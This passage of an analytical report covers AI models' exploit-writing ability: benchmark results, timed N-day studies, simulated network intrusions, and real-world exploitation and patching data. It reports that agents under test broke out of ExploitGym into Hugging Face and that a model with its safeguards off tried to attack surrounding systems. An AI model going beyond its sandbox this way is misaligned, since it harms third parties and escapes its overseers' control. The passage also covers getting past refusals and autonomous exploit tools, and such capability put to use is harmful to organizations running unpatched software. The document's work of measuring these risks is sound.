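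Better exploit writing may help attackers more than defenders, because a defender can fix a known flaw without exploiting it. In the search model, the number of flaws an attacker can use is the number known only to the attacker multiplied by the share the attacker can exploit. When both sides find 75 percent of 1,000 flaws, about 190 are known only to the attacker. If the attacker can exploit a tenth of those, about 19 are usable. If AI raises that share to 40 percent, about 75 are usable, even though the defender searches as well as before.

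Defenders can also use a working exploit to prove that a bug report is real and urgent, whereas a crash proves only that the bug exists. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both noticed that Claude Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them choose which minor flaws to fix. A model's failure to exploit a flaw doesn't prove that the flaw is harmless, because a better model or a skilled person may still succeed.

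### Three benchmarks

In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions, while the other models they tried exploited none.

Later tests used much harder targets. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, a model received the vulnerable program, its source code and the published fix, and had three attempts of up to 300 turns each. All of V8's usual protections stayed on. Automatic checks recorded which of 16 steps the model reached, from running the faulty code to executing commands of the attacker's choice.

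Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws and wrote complete exploits for 18. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eight publicly available models, triggered 27 and completed no exploits under the same conditions. It completed one when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 each on average and about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

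Mythos Preview does not seem to have simply copied published exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee on one exploit. Lee and another expert had once discussed the approach it used and dismissed that approach as too complex.

ExploitGym covers more software under easier conditions. It has 898 fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and projects covered by OSS-Fuzz. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, and the standard test turns protections off. Mythos Preview gained control through the intended flaw in 157 cases within the two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow a complete exploit, so Mythos Preview succeeded on about a quarter of those. Lee and Brumley object to time limits like ExploitGym's, which they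 say penalize models whose providers respond slowly.

In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview gained control through a different flaw from the one it was supposed to use. Agents that look for any route to the goal can also be dangerous outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a later test based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

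The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures how much money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency. The model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it, and the theft is simulated. Anthropic, which helped develop the benchmark, tested models on 12 contracts whose real exploits became public after January 1, 2026, later than any tested model's training data. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. Anthropic also calculated that the amount its models stole had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That rate depends on a few contracts that held a lot of money, and a model that has already exploited all 12 has little room to improve.

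### Later models and newer flaws

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 and 30.3 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70 and 22 percent. If OpenAI's ExploitGym runs are comparable with earlier runs, GPT-6 Astra exploited about two thirds of the flaws that allow a complete exploit.

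The ExploitBench score seems to be the average share of the benchmark's 16 steps that a model reached, not the share of flaws it exploited, so a model can score well while rarely finishing an exploit. The security company FireCompass quotes an Anthropic table that gives Mythos 5 a score of 78 percent and GPT-5.5 a score of 34 percent, but GPT-5.5 had completed exploits for at most two of the 41 flaws, or 5 percent. Only a perfect score shows how often a model finished, because it requires a complete exploit every time.

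A model may also have read about old flaws during training. To address this, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. Sol's drop is probably exaggerated, because the new test appears to count only complete exploits. That can't explain Astra's drop, so either Astra had benefited from knowing about the old flaws or the new ones were harder.

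Still, 39 percent on flaws that had been public for at most a few months is about what Mythos Preview scored on the older set in May. During the new test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

For N-days, speed matters as much as the success rate. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic turned off the safeguards on Claude models, gave the models recently published fixes, and timed how long they took to exploit the flaws.

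The first sample was 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Mozilla publishes a fix in its source code before it sends users the update, and the median wait for these fixes was 19 days. Mythos Preview triggered the first of the 18 flaws after about 12 minutes and 14 of them within roughly three hours. It finished its first complete exploit in just under an hour and its eighth after about 12 hours.

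These times are the fastest of three tries, and the totals assume that the attempts on all the flaws run at the same time. The researchers tested this part of Firefox by itself, so an attacker targeting the full browser would still have to escape the website's compartment.

The second sample was 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the program files before and after each fix and Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in computing charges. It wrote eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. All 21 flaws let somebody with a limited account take full control of the computer, so an attacker would first need a way onto it.

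The table separates flaws the models only triggered from flaws they wrote a complete exploit for. The best publicly available model was GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 4.8 on the other two sets.

| Flaws tested | Triggered by Mythos Preview | Fully exploited by Mythos Preview | Triggered by best public model | Fully exploited by best public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 | 37 | 18 | 27 | 0 |
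| Firefox fixes: 18 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows fixes: 21 | 18 | 8 | 15 | 0 |

In all three sets, the public model was much closer to Mythos Preview at triggering flaws than at completing exploits. Counting triggered flaws as exploits would greatly overstate what public models could do in spring 2026 and roughly double Mythos Preview's results.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14. These crashes alone don't prove the ratings wrong, because Microsoft was forecasting exploitation. But the model also wrote a complete exploit for one flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely", its lowest category.

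Xiao and colleagues compared these times with how fast updates arrive. Mythos Preview would have had its first Firefox exploit 18 days before Mozilla released the version with the fix. For Windows, they used the schedule of Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations and is probably faster than most. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of an organization's computers, and it forces a restart on day 11. The researchers calculated that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any computer received the update.

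For comparison, they also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. Another of their examples is the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. Those 59 days do not measure how long it takes to write an exploit, because WannaCry's creators used one that was older than the fix and had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

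The results don't fully support the conclusion that one person can now turn a month of fixes into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview completed exploits for fewer than half of the flaws in each sample, and the Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. The researchers also picked types of flaws for which a machine can check whether an exploit works. But one or two exploits a month would be enough for an attacker if many computers stay out of date for a week or more.

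### Did Mythos Preview change the balance?

Attackers need exploits and defenders mostly don't, so it matters whether AI has improved more at writing exploits or at finding bugs. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. In June 2026, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

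Some skeptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and that several older benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the two models. Much of the seven-month lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and the simulated networks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic ran its own models on the first three, although the developers of ExploitBench checked Anthropic's results and transcripts on their benchmark. AISI ran its own tests.

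Epoch AI could not show a similar jump in the ability to find flaws. It counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organizations, which were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, the company that searched OpenSSL, says that even small open models recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview, but recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

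On this evidence, AI improved most clearly at writing exploits, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders also benefited somewhat. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intruder has to do much more than exploit one program. AISI tests whether AI agents can do this in simulated company networks, where an agent has to move from one computer to the next without human help.

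AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first success. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

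The network for The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and the agent started with access to it. Nobody tried to stop the attack, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. For these reasons, AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company.

A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded from GPT-5.5's results that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

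AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in, so an agent had to discover one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical problem unrelated to the test stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

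Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone was not enough to succeed, but they don't show how the newer models would have done without it.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking skills, sets models challenges on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from between 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any top-level challenges.

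### What laboratory success leaves out

The models in these experiments ran without safeguards, an option ordinary customers don't have. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write even a proof of concept. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient criminal might therefore still get past the safeguards, or might use a weaker model with fewer restrictions. The refusals also deprive defenders of a way to check whether a report is urgent. OpenAI planned to loosen the limits for defenders it has approved.

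The experiments also gave the model its target. A real attacker has to find organizations that still run the vulnerable version and have something worth stealing, and then get the exploit to them. For the Windows flaws, the attacker must first get onto the computer some other way. Reusing an exploit spreads the cost of writing it over many break-ins. If an exploit costs $2,000 to write and works against 100 companies, it adds $20 to the cost of each break-in.

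Avoiding detection is harder to judge from these results. The models could retry as often as their budgets allowed, with no penalty for crashing the test machine. On a real network, repeated crashes could alert the defenders, and an attacker may get only one try. ExploitBench partly accounts for this by counting an exploit only if it works three times in a row, but it doesn't test whether defenders would notice the attack.

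Criminals also have to turn access into money. SCONE-bench comes closest to measuring this, because flawed smart contracts hold money directly. But it values the stolen cryptocurrency at that day's exchange rate, and a thief selling millions of dollars' worth at once would probably get less. Breaking into an ordinary company is only the first step in theft or extortion, and none of these tests covers the later steps.

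Some of the experiments' limits may instead make them understate what attackers could do with AI. A spy agency might allow more than two hours, 300 turns or a fixed amount of computing for an important target. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further into AISI's networks as the budget grew, up to the largest budget tested. A skilled attacker could also take over wherever the model got stuck.

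The effect of making exploits easier to write depends on whether the difficulty of writing them was holding attackers back. It was not for a flaw as famous as the one in Log4j, which attackers were using within days without AI. Of the many flaws that have never turned up in an attack, some are useless to an attacker, but others may have gone unused only because nobody thought an exploit was worth weeks of an expert's time. Easier exploit writing would matter most for that second group, and attackers would then start to use a wider range of flaws.

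## Attacks observed in the real world

If AI has made exploits easier to write, attackers should now be using more flaws, or using them sooner. In 2026, Google's threat intelligence group published data showing a sharp rise in attacks on serious flaws. VulnCheck, the company that disputed the number of fixes from Project Glasswing, published data the same year showing that early attacks on new flaws had barely increased. Its researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that people had exaggerated the danger.

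### Google's count

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). AI does not explain all of this growth. Greig (2026), covering the study for The Record, notes that submissions to the US government's vulnerability database had already risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. A handful of vendors also account for many of the 2026 disclosures.

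*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers used 0.23 percent of the new flaws, or about one in 431. But Google counted more exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The table converts Google's totals to monthly rates because the two periods differ in length.

| | All of 2025 | January to August 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
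|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 (10.6 a month) | 141 (17.6 a month) | up about 66% |
| Those rated high-risk | 28 (2.3 a month) | 75 (9.4 a month) | about four times as many |
| All the others | 99 (8.25 a month) | 66 (8.25 a month) | none |

The whole increase came from high-risk flaws. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the study, told Greig that exploiting such a flaw does notable, direct damage without any major obstacle, and that exploits for it usually work reliably and on a wide scale. Google's analysts assign the ratings, so part of the rise could come from rating flaws more severely, for instance if they raise a flaw's rating once attacks begin, but it would take a large change in their habits to produce a fourfold increase.

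Zero-days account for part of the rise, with attackers using about eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. But August 2026 had 22, and the other seven months averaged nine or ten. N-days grew faster, from two or three a month to six or seven, so Google's researchers attributed most of the growth to them. They thought it "possible" that attackers were using AI to study fixes and public announcements, but the counts do not show which attackers used AI.

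### Two ways to read the same numbers

The 0.23 percent figure and the fourfold rise are both correct, but they measure different things, so people can cite the first to argue that the alarm is exaggerated and the second to argue that attackers are gaining.

The percentage of disclosed flaws that are exploited depends on how many flaws defenders disclose, so defenders can lower it by searching harder, even if they do not prevent a single attack. If disclosures had stayed at January's level of 5,045 a month, the same 141 exploited flaws would have been 0.35 percent of the total. The percentage is still useful to a company deciding which updates to install first, because it shows that most flaws can wait.

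The number of exploited flaws is closer to what victims care about, but it leaves out attacks that never happened because a defender fixed the flaw in time. If AI had helped defenders prevent 100 attacks and helped attackers carry out 50 more, the count would include only the 50.

The average of one in 431 also combines flaws that attackers use at very different rates. Google rated 69 percent of the 2026 flaws not credited to AI as low-risk and 28 percent as medium-risk, which leaves about 3 percent in the higher categories. If the same share holds for all of the roughly 60,000 flaws disclosed in the eight months, about 1,800 were high-risk, and attackers used about one in 25 of those and about one in 900 of the rest. These figures are rough because the 3 percent is what remains after rounding, but they suggest that the average understates the risk from a serious flaw.

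### Are the flaws that AI finds more dangerous?

Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably discovered let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine from elsewhere (remote code execution), compared with 26 percent of other flaws. This suggests that AI finds the kind of flaw that attackers want most.

Google's risk ratings are less alarming. Of the flaws probably found by AI, 58 percent were rated medium-risk, a much larger share than among other flaws, and 39 percent were rated low-risk. About 3 percent were rated higher, the same share as among other flaws. High-risk flaws account for the whole rise in attacks, and on these figures the flaws probably found by AI were no more likely than others to be high-risk.

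Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their AI agents mostly at infrastructure and at the places where a program decides whom to trust. Public records also miss many AI finds, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Finds credited to AI may be more serious than those that go uncredited, since companies have more reason to advertise serious ones.

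Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined whether attackers used AI-found flaws after publication. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list kept by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3 percent, by the end of June 2026. Garrity compared this with a general rate of 1.4 percent and concluded that AI-found flaws were not inherently more likely to be exploited.

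The two percentages are not directly comparable. VulnCheck first recorded 495 flaws as exploited in those six months, and the 1.4 percent is that number divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Without them, the general rate is about 1 percent. Counting only the 200 or so that attackers used within a month of publication brings it down to about 0.6 percent. At those rates, attackers would have used between six and ten of the 1,061 flaws on Garrity's list. They used 14, which may be slightly more than usual for flaws of that age, since most AI-found flaws are recent. This is weak evidence that flaws are more dangerous because an AI found them, since there are so few cases and researchers aim AI at important software.

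Garrity also tracked the flaws reported through Project Glasswing. By the time of his report, 126 had published CVE numbers, and attackers had exploited one. At the general rate, one or two would be expected. This is some evidence that publishing Glasswing's finds did not cause an immediate surge in attacks, but the sample is small and the flaws had been public for a few months at most.

### Why VulnCheck saw a smaller rise

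VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws grew by 10 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while CVE disclosures grew by 45 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. In the study of firms with access to Mythos Preview, disclosures also rose sharply, but the number exploited within a month did not.

The two lists are very different, which may help explain the gap between this and Google's 66 percent. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, and VulnCheck counted 495 in six. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 163 of VulnCheck's entries, about a third, are in content management systems, the software that runs many websites. Many of those are in small add-ons for WordPress. VulnCheck also includes old flaws that attackers have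 only now begun to use, while Google's 141 seem to be flaws that became public in the same eight months.

A rise that looks large on Google's list could therefore look small on VulnCheck's. The increase in high-risk flaws, about seven a month, would add about 42 in half a year, and VulnCheck's list grew by about 45. These may not be the same flaws, but the counts are compatible. Google's data also include July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month and zero-days jumped, while VulnCheck's end in June.

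If VulnCheck is right that early attacks held steady while disclosures soared, there are two likely explanations. Defenders may be finding mostly flaws that attackers would never have used, or attackers may have more flaws to choose from but not enough people, time or reason to use more of them. The second is more worrying because AI could remove the shortage of people and time. Garrity thinks that giving defenders access to the best models is more likely to help them than attackers, and he describes AI's effect so far as "real but modest". He adds that evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw becomes public, so the count for early 2026 will grow.

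### Is the average attack a week early or 80 days late?

According to VulnCheck, the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a seemingly contradictory figure from the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant's mean time to exploit was minus seven days, measured from the release of the fix. Czarniak takes this to mean that attackers often use a flaw a week before a fix exists.

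The mean time from fix to attack can be negative even if most attacks come after the fix. If attackers use six flaws five days after the fix and four others 25 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus five. A few zero-days that attackers used in secret for months can pull the mean far below zero.

The choice between mean and median does not explain the whole gap, though. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's report, breaks the 495 flaws down by delay:

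| Time from publication to first evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

VulnCheck's figure would be larger if it were a mean. The 55 oldest flaws alone would bring it to at least 160 days, even if attackers had used every other flaw on the day it became public. So the main difference must be in which flaws each organization counts.

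Google Cloud's review of 2025 defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was public, so every zero-day has a negative time to exploit. About three quarters of the exploited flaws that Google counted in 2025 were zero-days. If zero-days make up a similar share of the flaws in Mandiant's average, a negative mean is unsurprising. On VulnCheck's list, by contrast, less than a quarter of the flaws had been attacked by the day of publication, and more than a quarter had been public for over a year.

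Neither figure isolates the time it takes to turn a published fix into an exploit, which is what AI should change most. An attacker who exploits a flaw before the fix exists cannot have learned anything from the fix. Mandiant's mean could even rise as attackers got faster. If the attackers in the example above also began exploiting ten more flaws, each one day after its fix, they would be exploiting more flaws and working faster than before, but the mean would rise from minus seven days to minus three.

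VulnCheck's median could have fallen from 120 to 80 days because attackers became faster, or because there were more new flaws to attack and old ones made up less of the total. The number of flaws attacked within a month of publication hardly changed, so a rush of early attacks probably does not explain the drop.

### The first zero-day exploit attributed to AI

Investigators cannot tell from the totals what part AI played in any one attack; they need evidence from the attack itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports such evidence for a zero-day exploit that criminals probably developed with AI, the first that Google had identified. The exploit let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. The criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once.

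Google was highly confident that AI had helped because the code had tutorial-style explanations throughout and a severity score that a model seemed to have made up. Google did not believe the attackers had used its own Gemini model, and according to CyberScoop it also ruled out Anthropic's Mythos.

This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. According to Google's report, AI supported both steps, but CyberScoop reported that Google had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the flaw. A criminal could have found it by hand and asked a model to write the exploit.

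There are no known victims. Google alerted the tool's maker, which released a fix, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack. The attackers' mistakes had probably also made the exploit less likely to work, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The case shows that criminals had begun to use AI for zero-days by the spring of 2026. It was probably not the first such use, since more careful criminals could have gone undetected by removing the signs that exposed this attempt.

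### Two flaws that defenders' AI found

An AI research agent from Hacktron AI, working for defenders, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human help. Companies use this software to let staff and suppliers connect to their computers from elsewhere, so a flaw in it can give an intruder a way into the whole company. The flaw became public in February 2026, and Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days and five more within seven. They stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computers.

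The case fits Eric Rescorla's old worry that finding flaws can do harm. As far as anyone knows, no attacker was using this flaw before Hacktron's agent found it, and six groups were using it soon afterwards. Without the agent, though, an attacker might have found it first, and customers would have had no warning. Which outcome would have been worse depends on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw, and one case isn't enough to estimate that.

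Google has not said that these attackers used AI. Four days is not fast enough to suggest that they did, because attackers were exploiting Log4j within days in 2021. Google describes the confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

The PHP flaws of October 2026, known as PHP2Shell, looked more dangerous at first because PHP runs so much of the web. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. After word of the flaws leaked before fixes were released, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's December *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

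The attacks many people feared were slow to appear. SC Media UK reported that by October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The emergency fixes and the sites' precautions may have helped, and working exploits may have been harder to write than people expected. In a passage that also mentions the PHP fixes, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google on a flood of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't". Such exploits don't break into anything, but they waste defenders' time, much as invented bug reports wasted curl maintainers' time.

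In both cases AI helped defenders find the flaw, and the danger came from the delay between disclosure and repair. The BeyondTrust attackers caused real damage in that time, while the PHP attackers, who had a far larger target, seem to have achieved much less, at least in the first days.

### From a fix to an attack without a person

Anthropic's laboratory study showed that a model could turn recent fixes into exploits within hours. In November 2026, Google reported that attackers were trying this on real websites. Its analysts found a tool called exploit_agent on a server that the attackers had left exposed to the internet. Several AI models ran the tool together. It monitored popular web applications for new fixes, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. In September, Google had said that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind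 against real targets, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator wrote comments in Russian and called the tool a "pilot" in one of them.

This is the clearest evidence so far that attackers have automated the step from fix to exploit, but the reports don't show how well the tool worked. The server also held ordinary hacking scripts, and the thief may have used those to steal some or all of the data. Google has not said how many of the tool's exploits succeeded, or how long after each fix it attacked. Without those figures, nobody can compare the tool's performance with the laboratory results.

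Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on N-days than to search for zero-days, because a published fix narrows down the code the model has to study. This would explain why N-days grew faster than zero-days in Google's count. If so, AI could make attacks more common without helping attackers find flaws that defenders had missed.

In late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and used them as zero-days. After the flaws became public, security researchers and the firm Huntress produced working exploits with AI in less than a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that reached hundreds of organizations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic, found that the attackers had gained control of one organization's whole network within minutes. Investigators believe AI produced this campaign's exploits,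 though they have less direct evidence than Google had from the exposed server.

Other attackers use AI for the later stages of a break-in, with open-source tools that security testers built to check their own networks. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, since at least August against targets including banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. Both criminals and groups that Google suspects of spying for China use such tools. Defenders can run them too, as they could with Metasploit in the 2000s.

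For now the tools are fairly easy to detect because they work fast and leave many traces, which Google describes as trading "stealth for velocity". A hospital with security staff on duty might notice such an intruder where it would have missed a patient human one, but a small company with nobody watching gets no such benefit. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models behind them improve.

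## How quickly fixes reach users

The automated tool that Google's analysts found in November 2026 started from published fixes. A fix protects only the computers that have installed it, so publishing one increases the risk to other computers for a while.

The attacks on WordPress in July 2026 show how little time users may have to install a fix. WordPress released its fix on July 17. Searchlight Cyber held back the technical details so that website owners could update first, but other researchers compared the old and new code and began publishing proofs of concept within hours. The first probe reached a network of decoy machines the next morning, according to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* (2026), and by midnight a mass campaign had begun.

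Automatic updates worked for the sites that had switched them on. But Pantheon's *The AI Exploitation Era* reports that when the flaw became public, 25 percent of organizations running WordPress had at least one vulnerable server facing the internet, and that share fell by only about half in the first day. About one in eight organizations was therefore still exposed as the attacks started. Pantheon sells WordPress hosting, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

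### Chrome as a fast defender

Google's Chrome team probably moves as fast as any large software maker. AI drafts fixes for most of the flaws it handles, and other AI agents now write tests for those fixes on every type of device Chrome supports, which can save a developer weeks. Google says it takes one or two days to assess, fix, test and release.

Chrome's code is public, so attackers can read a fix as soon as developers add it, but an ordinary change takes weeks to reach most users. To shorten this patch gap, Google copies security fixes, depending on their severity, straight into the version that most people run. It releases security updates weekly, and in July 2026 it was testing two a week. If developers finish fixes at a steady rate and each one waits for the next release, a second weekly release cuts the average wait from three and a half days to less than two. Even that is longer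 than an attacker may need, since Claude Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour in Anthropic's study of N-days.

Users cause the next delay. Chrome downloads updates in the background, but an update takes effect only when the browser restarts, and people put that off. Google thinks this wait can significantly increase the risk. Since version 150, Chrome on a Mac restarts itself if an update is pending and no windows are open. Google is also working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs, which would make most restarts unnecessary.

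Google can do all this because it writes the code, controls the releases and can install updates on users' machines. Most organizations depend on other companies for at least one of those steps.

### Measured patching times

The broadest data come from Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition looked at how more than 13,000 organizations handled the flaws in CISA's KEV catalog during 2025, according to CyberScoop. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes an analysis of more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys contributed. In the table, which combines the two, an instance is one flaw on one system.

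| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited flaws that organizations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix such a flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |
| Instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |
| Instances fixed before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Total instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

Every percentage got worse even though organizations closed more instances. They closed about 343 million within 28 days of listing in 2025, up 59 percent from about 216 million in 2024, but the total number of instances rose by 78 percent. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, said that telling people to patch faster no longer helps because "It's impossible", IT Brew's *By the numbers* reported.

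Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because the two figures measure different things. Suppose a company has a flaw on 100 computers and fixes 90 in the first week and the last ten after six weeks. The typical computer is safe within a week, but the company is exposed for six weeks, and an intruder may need only one of those last ten computers. About 9 percent of the instances in 2025, or 47 million, had no foreseeable fix.

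Qualys sells patching tools, and Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap. That is a reasonable view, but the data show only that current methods are falling behind. The data also describe 2025, before AI systems found hundreds of flaws in single programs. That year, attackers got into organizations more often through software flaws than through stolen passwords, a first in the nearly 20 years of Verizon's report. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), the researchers blamed the patching backlog more than AI. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant also did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

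Figures for how quickly attackers move are less reliable. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a website that puts the 2018 average at 2.3 years, about thirteen times as long, and the April 2026 average at 20 hours. If the website groups flaws by the date they became public, its newest averages are bound to be short, because nobody could yet have taken a year to exploit a flaw from April 2026. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports a smaller drop in the median time for a flaw to enter CISA's catalog, from 8.5 days to five, which is still far shorter than 43 days.

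### Organizations that patch slowly

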